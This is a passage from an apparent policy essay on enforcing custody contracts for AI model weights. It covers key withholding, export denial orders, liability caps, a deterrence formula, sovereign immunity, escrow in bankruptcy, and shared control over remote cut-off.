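| Court order | Judge | Days, for a temporary order | People and companies the court can punish | Stop use |
| Criminal and export penalties | Prosecutors and export officials | Usually years | People they can arrest and companies they can fine | Deter |
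| Measures between states | Home government | Days to years | Host government | Deter, and sometimes stop use |

### Stopping use

Withholding the key is the fastest remedy, and the developer can do it without going to court or entering the custodian's country. The Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule requires the approved software to wipe its key if a renewal does not arrive. But this works only on software that requests renewals. A custodian with a readable copy of the weights can load it into any serving program, on machines that never contact the broker. Withholding the key then shuts down the official service for its honest users but does not stop the secret copy.

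Ending updates penalizes even a custodian that has stolen the model, but the effect is slow because the custodian keeps the stolen model and falls behind only as better ones appear. Chips already installed also keep working after deliveries stop, so a chip embargo mainly limits how far the custodian can expand.

The US government can stop deliveries quickly. BIS's *Penalties* explains that a denial order bars a company from all transactions covered by US export regulations and makes it unlawful for others to take part in those transactions with the company. To prevent an imminent or ongoing violation, an official can issue a temporary order without hearing from the company first. The order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. BIS widened the range of goods and services at stake on 16 November 2026, when it added controls on advanced chips and some remote use of foreign data centres, according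 to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A court can order a custodian to stop using the weights or to delete them. AWS's standard customer agreement (2026) sends most disputes with American customers to arbitration but lets either side go to court to stop the misuse of intellectual property. In extraordinary cases, American trade-secret law allows a judge to order property seized without warning its holder. But a custodian with no staff or assets in the United States can ignore an American judge unless a local court issues a similar order.

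The wording of a deletion clause matters too. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern ordinary business customers, require each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for copies in automated backups, which must stay confidential for as long as they exist. That exception is sensible for emails, but in a custody contract it would allow the data centre in the earlier example to keep its 28 forgotten backups.

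### Why money cannot restore secrecy

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a supplier fails to deliver chips, the buyer can use the money to get chips elsewhere. A developer whose weights have leaked can use the money to train another model, but the thief still has the old one and can copy it for others. People harmed by the leaked model usually get nothing from the contract, because they didn't sign it.

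The developer may not recover much in damages. Under AWS's standard agreement, neither side is liable for lost profits or for "the value of your content", which for a developer would include its weights. The agreement also caps total liability, with narrow exceptions, at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms have a similar 12-month cap and also exclude lost profits.

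Neither document is a custody contract. Large developers presumably negotiate their own terms with cloud companies, and the public cannot see what those terms provide for lost weights. But a smaller developer would likely start from the standard terms, which show how reluctant suppliers are to accept liability for their customers' secrets. For customers in the European Union, AWS removes the liability limits when a party acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A deliberate theft by AWS could therefore cost it far more than an ordinary mistake, if the developer could prove who was responsible.

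The parties can instead agree in advance on a sum for each kind of breach, which spares the developer from proving what a secret was worth. Microsoft's right to impose financial penalties on G42 through London arbitration may work this way. English courts won't enforce such a sum if it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. A developer has a strong interest in secrecy, so a large sum could be enforceable. A sum several times larger than any plausible loss would be harder to defend, but it may take one that large to deter a breach.

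### How large a penalty must be

A custodian that cares only about money will keep the terms if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose that stealing a model would be worth $5 billion to the custodian, which has a 30% chance of being caught. To deter the theft, the penalty must exceed $5 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $16.7 billion. A $10 billion fine would have an expected cost of only $3 billion, so the theft would still be profitable.

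The required penalty would be lower for a stolen object that the police could return. If detection also eliminated the $5 billion gain, a penalty of about $11.7 billion would be enough, since 0.7 × 5 = 0.3 × 11.7. But a custodian may still have a copy of the weights after paying the fine.

The penalty deters a custodian only to the extent that the developer can prove its case and collect the money. If the developer can do so in only half of the cases it detects, the effective probability falls from 30% to 15% and the necessary penalty doubles to $33.3 billion. Delay also weakens the threat. A custodian that discounts future costs by 10% a year and expects to pay four years after the theft would need to face a penalty of about $24.4 billion instead of $16.7 billion.

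A standard cloud contract caps the custodian's liability at what the developer pays it in a year. If that is $200 million (also an invented figure), the expected cost of the theft to the custodian is $60 million, about 1% of the gain. The theft would be profitable even if detection were certain.

The maximum American export penalties are higher. A civil fine can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government normally raises the fixed amount each year for inflation but cancelled the 2026 increase (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026). At the fixed amount, it would take about 44,500 violations to reach $16.7 billion, so the deterrent effect depends on the value of the transaction. A stolen file has no sale price, and the custodian's lawyers would argue for a low value.

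If the authorities did value the file at the full $5 billion, deterrence would depend on the size of the penalty relative to that gain. A penalty of twice the gain deters only if the chance of detection is above one half, and a penalty of three times the gain only if it is above one third.

| Penalty | Maximum for a $5 billion gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract limit, with $200 million in annual fees | $0.2 billion | No chance is high enough |
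| US civil export fine, at twice the value | $10 billion | Over 50% |
| US criminal fine on an organisation for trade-secret theft, at three times the value | $15 billion | Over 33% |
| Proposed export fine, at four times the value | $20 billion | Over 25% |

At a 30% chance of detection, only the last fine, four times the value of the transaction, would be enough, and it isn't law. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the existing fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. When members pressed him, he suggested starting at that level or going "dramatically higher", according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026)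 noted that pending legislation could raise the fines.

Actual penalties have been far smaller. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to a restricted Chinese chipmaker through South Korea. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that this was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed, and that the shipments had ended in June 2022, more than three and a half years earlier. American export penalties totaled about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. That was at least 18 times the previous year's total, but about one fiftieth of what the example requires.

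The chance of detection may also be well below 30%. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year. A member of Congress said at the February hearing that BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas. An officer can confirm that a server is where the licence says it should be, but is unlikely to notice if someone has copied a file from it. Export penalties apply only to breaches of export law, and BIS does not currently enforce its entry for closed weights. A custodian in a friendly country could break its contract with the developer without breaking any American export rule.

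### What the formula leaves out

A company can't pay more than it has. If the custodian is worth $8 billion, a $16.7 billion penalty can cost it at most $8 billion, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 62.5% to deter the theft.

A custodian that breaks the terms may lose more from the end of the relationship than from any fine. If it expects $20 billion in future profits from newer models and American chips, a 30% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $6 billion, which is more than the gain from breaking the terms. For a commercial custodian, the threat of losing this future business is probably the most effective deterrent. It weakens as the relationship deteriorates, because a custodian that already expects to lose its supply of chips has less reason to comply.

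An employee offered $20 million by a foreign agency to copy the weights will not be thinking about the company's future profits. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully violates the export control statute faces up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison could deter an individual more than a fine deters a company, provided the employee's country would prosecute or extradite them.

Better monitoring is usually more practical than larger fines. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% halves the penalty needed for deterrence, to $8.3 billion, and the developer can install cameras and set up logging without waiting for Congress to act.

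### When the custodian is a state

A government that takes the weights can claim sovereign immunity, a defence that companies lack. One country's courts generally do not judge another country's government or seize its property. There are exceptions, and lawyers treat winning a judgment and collecting the money as separate problems.

If the government has agreed to arbitration, winning is the easier part. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions, such as an unfair hearing or a conflict with basic public policy. Judges do not reconsider whether the arbitrators were right. In the United States and Britain, a government that has agreed in writing to arbitrate generally can't use immunity to block a case to enforce the award.

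Collecting is harder because the developer can usually seize only property that the state uses for commerce, unless the state has consented to more. It cannot seize embassies, warships or most central bank reserves. In 2012 a hedge fund that held unpaid Argentine debt persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release within weeks. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which Russia had broken up. Russia refused to pay and was still challenging the awards in Dutch courts in 2025.

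Even damages of three times the Yukos sum wouldn't deter a government that expects never to pay. A developer should therefore ask the host government to waive immunity from both judgment and seizure, and to leave a deposit with a bank in a third country. The bank would have to pay out the deposit if arbitrators found a breach. This would let the developer collect, but the deposit would rarely be large enough to deter a breach, since few governments would lock up billions of dollars to host a model.

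The developer also has to decide who must sign the contract. The law usually treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so an award against one does not reach the other's assets. This separation can also excuse the breach. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which frees a party from liability for failures it cannot control, and AWS's version includes "acts or orders of government". If a host government orders its own company to surrender the weights, the company can argue that the order was beyond its control.

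A custodian that breaks the terms on its own government's orders may be excused under the contract's force majeure clause, which covers events beyond a party's control. In 1974 the Polish government banned sugar exports after a poor harvest, and Rolimpex, the state's sugar trader, failed to deliver sugar it had sold to a London merchant. Britain's highest court ruled in 1978 that the ban excused Rolimpex because the company was independent enough of the government. A custody contract should therefore exclude orders from the custodian's own government from the force majeure clause, and the government should sign separately.

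If the host government still refuses to pay or return anything, the developer has to turn to its own government, which can always withhold favours, such as new chip licences. If the host has broken an obligation to the developer's state, international law also allows that state to suspend some of its own obligations to the host, in proportion to the injury, until the host complies. Breaking a contract with a company is generally not enough, so the two governments need an agreement between them, which Microsoft and G42's 2024 arrangement lacked.

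The host country can retaliate too. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing, the Dutch company ASML leads in chipmaking machines, and China dominates the supply of materials such as lithium. A host with such leverage, or with an American air base, might persuade Washington to drop the matter. The developer can ask its government to act but can't force it to.

### When the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws

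The custodian can also be the injured party. It may have built a data centre around a model whose developer then goes bankrupt, loses interest or is ordered to stop.

In an American bankruptcy, the court-appointed trustee can abandon the developer's contracts. Section 365(n) of the bankruptcy code lets a licensee of trade secrets or other intellectual property keep its licence anyway, as long as it keeps paying. The trustee doesn't have to provide updates or support, and could well argue that running a key broker counts as support. If a court agreed, the host would still have the right to use the weights but would be unable to decrypt them.

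The broker could also stop working before any court considered the question. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer enters bankruptcy. If the developer's broker ran on AWS, the developer's bankruptcy could cause a hospital abroad to lose its model with little warning. A custodian should ask where the broker runs and who will pay for it if the developer fails.

Escrow is better suited to this risk, because a neutral agent can hold the key and release it if the developer fails. For AI, Codekeeper recommends further triggers, including when the developer retires a model version without allowing enough time to adapt, or raises prices above an agreed threshold. A release may permanently end the developer's control of its weights. The developer should therefore insist that the agent release the key only to approved hardware, so that the weights stay secret even if it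 goes bankrupt.

A provider can often withdraw access without breaking its contract. Anthropic can end its standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend the service without liability if the law prohibits the service, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, unless it has to do so sooner to comply with the law. SCL's *Chat Ts&Cs* (2026) describes a Queen Mary University of London project that surveyed 20 standard contracts from 13 AI providers. Solicitors Journal reports from the project's findings that many providers may end the contract at will and that some can change their list of supported countries during the contract.

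When the developer's government forbids performance, a force majeure clause excuses the developer but does little for the custodian. At best, it also excuses the custodian from promises to its own customers that it can no longer keep. Solicitors Journal suggests that large deals exclude export orders from these clauses and allocate the risk explicitly. The developer would identify and obtain the licences it needs, and the customer would promise to respect their conditions. After an order, the developer would have to try to overcome the disruption and restore the service as soon as the law allowed.

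Escrow doesn't solve this problem either. American export law applies to controlled technology abroad, so an escrow agent in Switzerland might need an American licence to release the key after an order like the one against Fable 5. If the agent disregarded the order, a denial order would cut it off from American suppliers and customers, a risk few agents would take for a client.

### The dispute over remote cut-off

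The developer sees the power to cut off a custodian as a safety measure, but the host sees that a foreign company, or the government behind it, can switch off a system its hospitals and cyber-defence teams use, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this with work by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on states that control the hubs of global networks and can deny others access. They argue that the United States did this with AI in June 2026, and they expect repeated cut-offs to drive other countries towards alternative suppliers.

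Even if the June order was an exception, a host cannot plan a hospital's systems around the hope that a foreign government will show restraint. Those who consider it an exception point out that the government restored most access within weeks, and that American developers have good reason to oppose another order because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski answer, more persuasively, that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and that the June order overrode the developer's commercial interest anyway.

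The developer can reasonably keep the power to cut off the model, because a host can hardly ask for a model that must keep running after its custodian has tried to steal it. The dispute is over who decides whether a cut-off is justified and how much warning the host gets.

Sharing the power to renew would address the first point. The approved software could require two of three parties to sign each renewal: the developer, the host government and a neutral body. This would prevent the developer from stopping the model alone and the host from keeping it running alone after a theft. It is safer for the developer than sharing the decryption key, because the host and the neutral body could together keep the model running but could not read the weights. However, the home government could no longer stop the model by ordering the developer to do so, and officials who want that power might refuse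 to license the export.

A notice period is easier to accept. The parties could agree on immediate cut-off for theft or tampering and 30 days' notice for anything else, using 30-day renewals like those suggested earlier for a close ally. For a theft, the developer and the neutral body would jointly sign a command to stop the software immediately, but a custodian stealing the weights could unplug the network cable before the command arrived.

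Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and enforceable guarantees of continuity. Compensation could make these guarantees credible. If the home government had to pay the host for any cut-off that did not follow a breach, it would have less reason to use the model as leverage in a trade dispute. Cut-offs are also much easier to deter than theft. A host notices immediately when its model stops, so detection is practically certain, and the payment has to be only slightly larger than what the home government hoped to gain.
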